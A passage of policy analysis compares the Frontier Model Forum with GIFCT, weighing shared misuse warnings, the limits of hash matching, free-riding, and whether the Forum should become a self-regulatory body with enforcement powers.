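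Like GIFCT's hashes, warnings about criminals who misuse AI models are easy to share and help every member, so developers will probably keep sharing them. Delaying a profitable model costs a developer far more than sharing warnings, and nothing in GIFCT's record suggests that such a forum could persuade a member to do it. Meta's abandoned US fact-checking programme is a closer comparison for that decision.

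The technical side of GIFCT's success carries over only in part. Hashes did not reliably match even edited copies of the Christchurch video, and someone who wants dangerous help from an AI model can reword the request indefinitely. Developers would therefore have to share descriptions of methods, which are harder to match and more sensitive than hashes. If every developer used the same test for biological dangers, they would also all miss the same ones.

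Free-riding is also more dangerous in AI than at GIFCT, because a developer that skips its safety tests could cause an accident that hurts everyone. According to Thomas, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum in April.

Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", but turning it into a full SRO could damage its collection of warnings, the part of its work most likely to succeed, because companies are less willing to confide in a body that can fine them. For the same reason, aviation protects people who report problems, and INPO leaves fines to the NRC. It would probably be better for the Forum to keep collecting warnings and for a separate body to have the power to inspect and punish.
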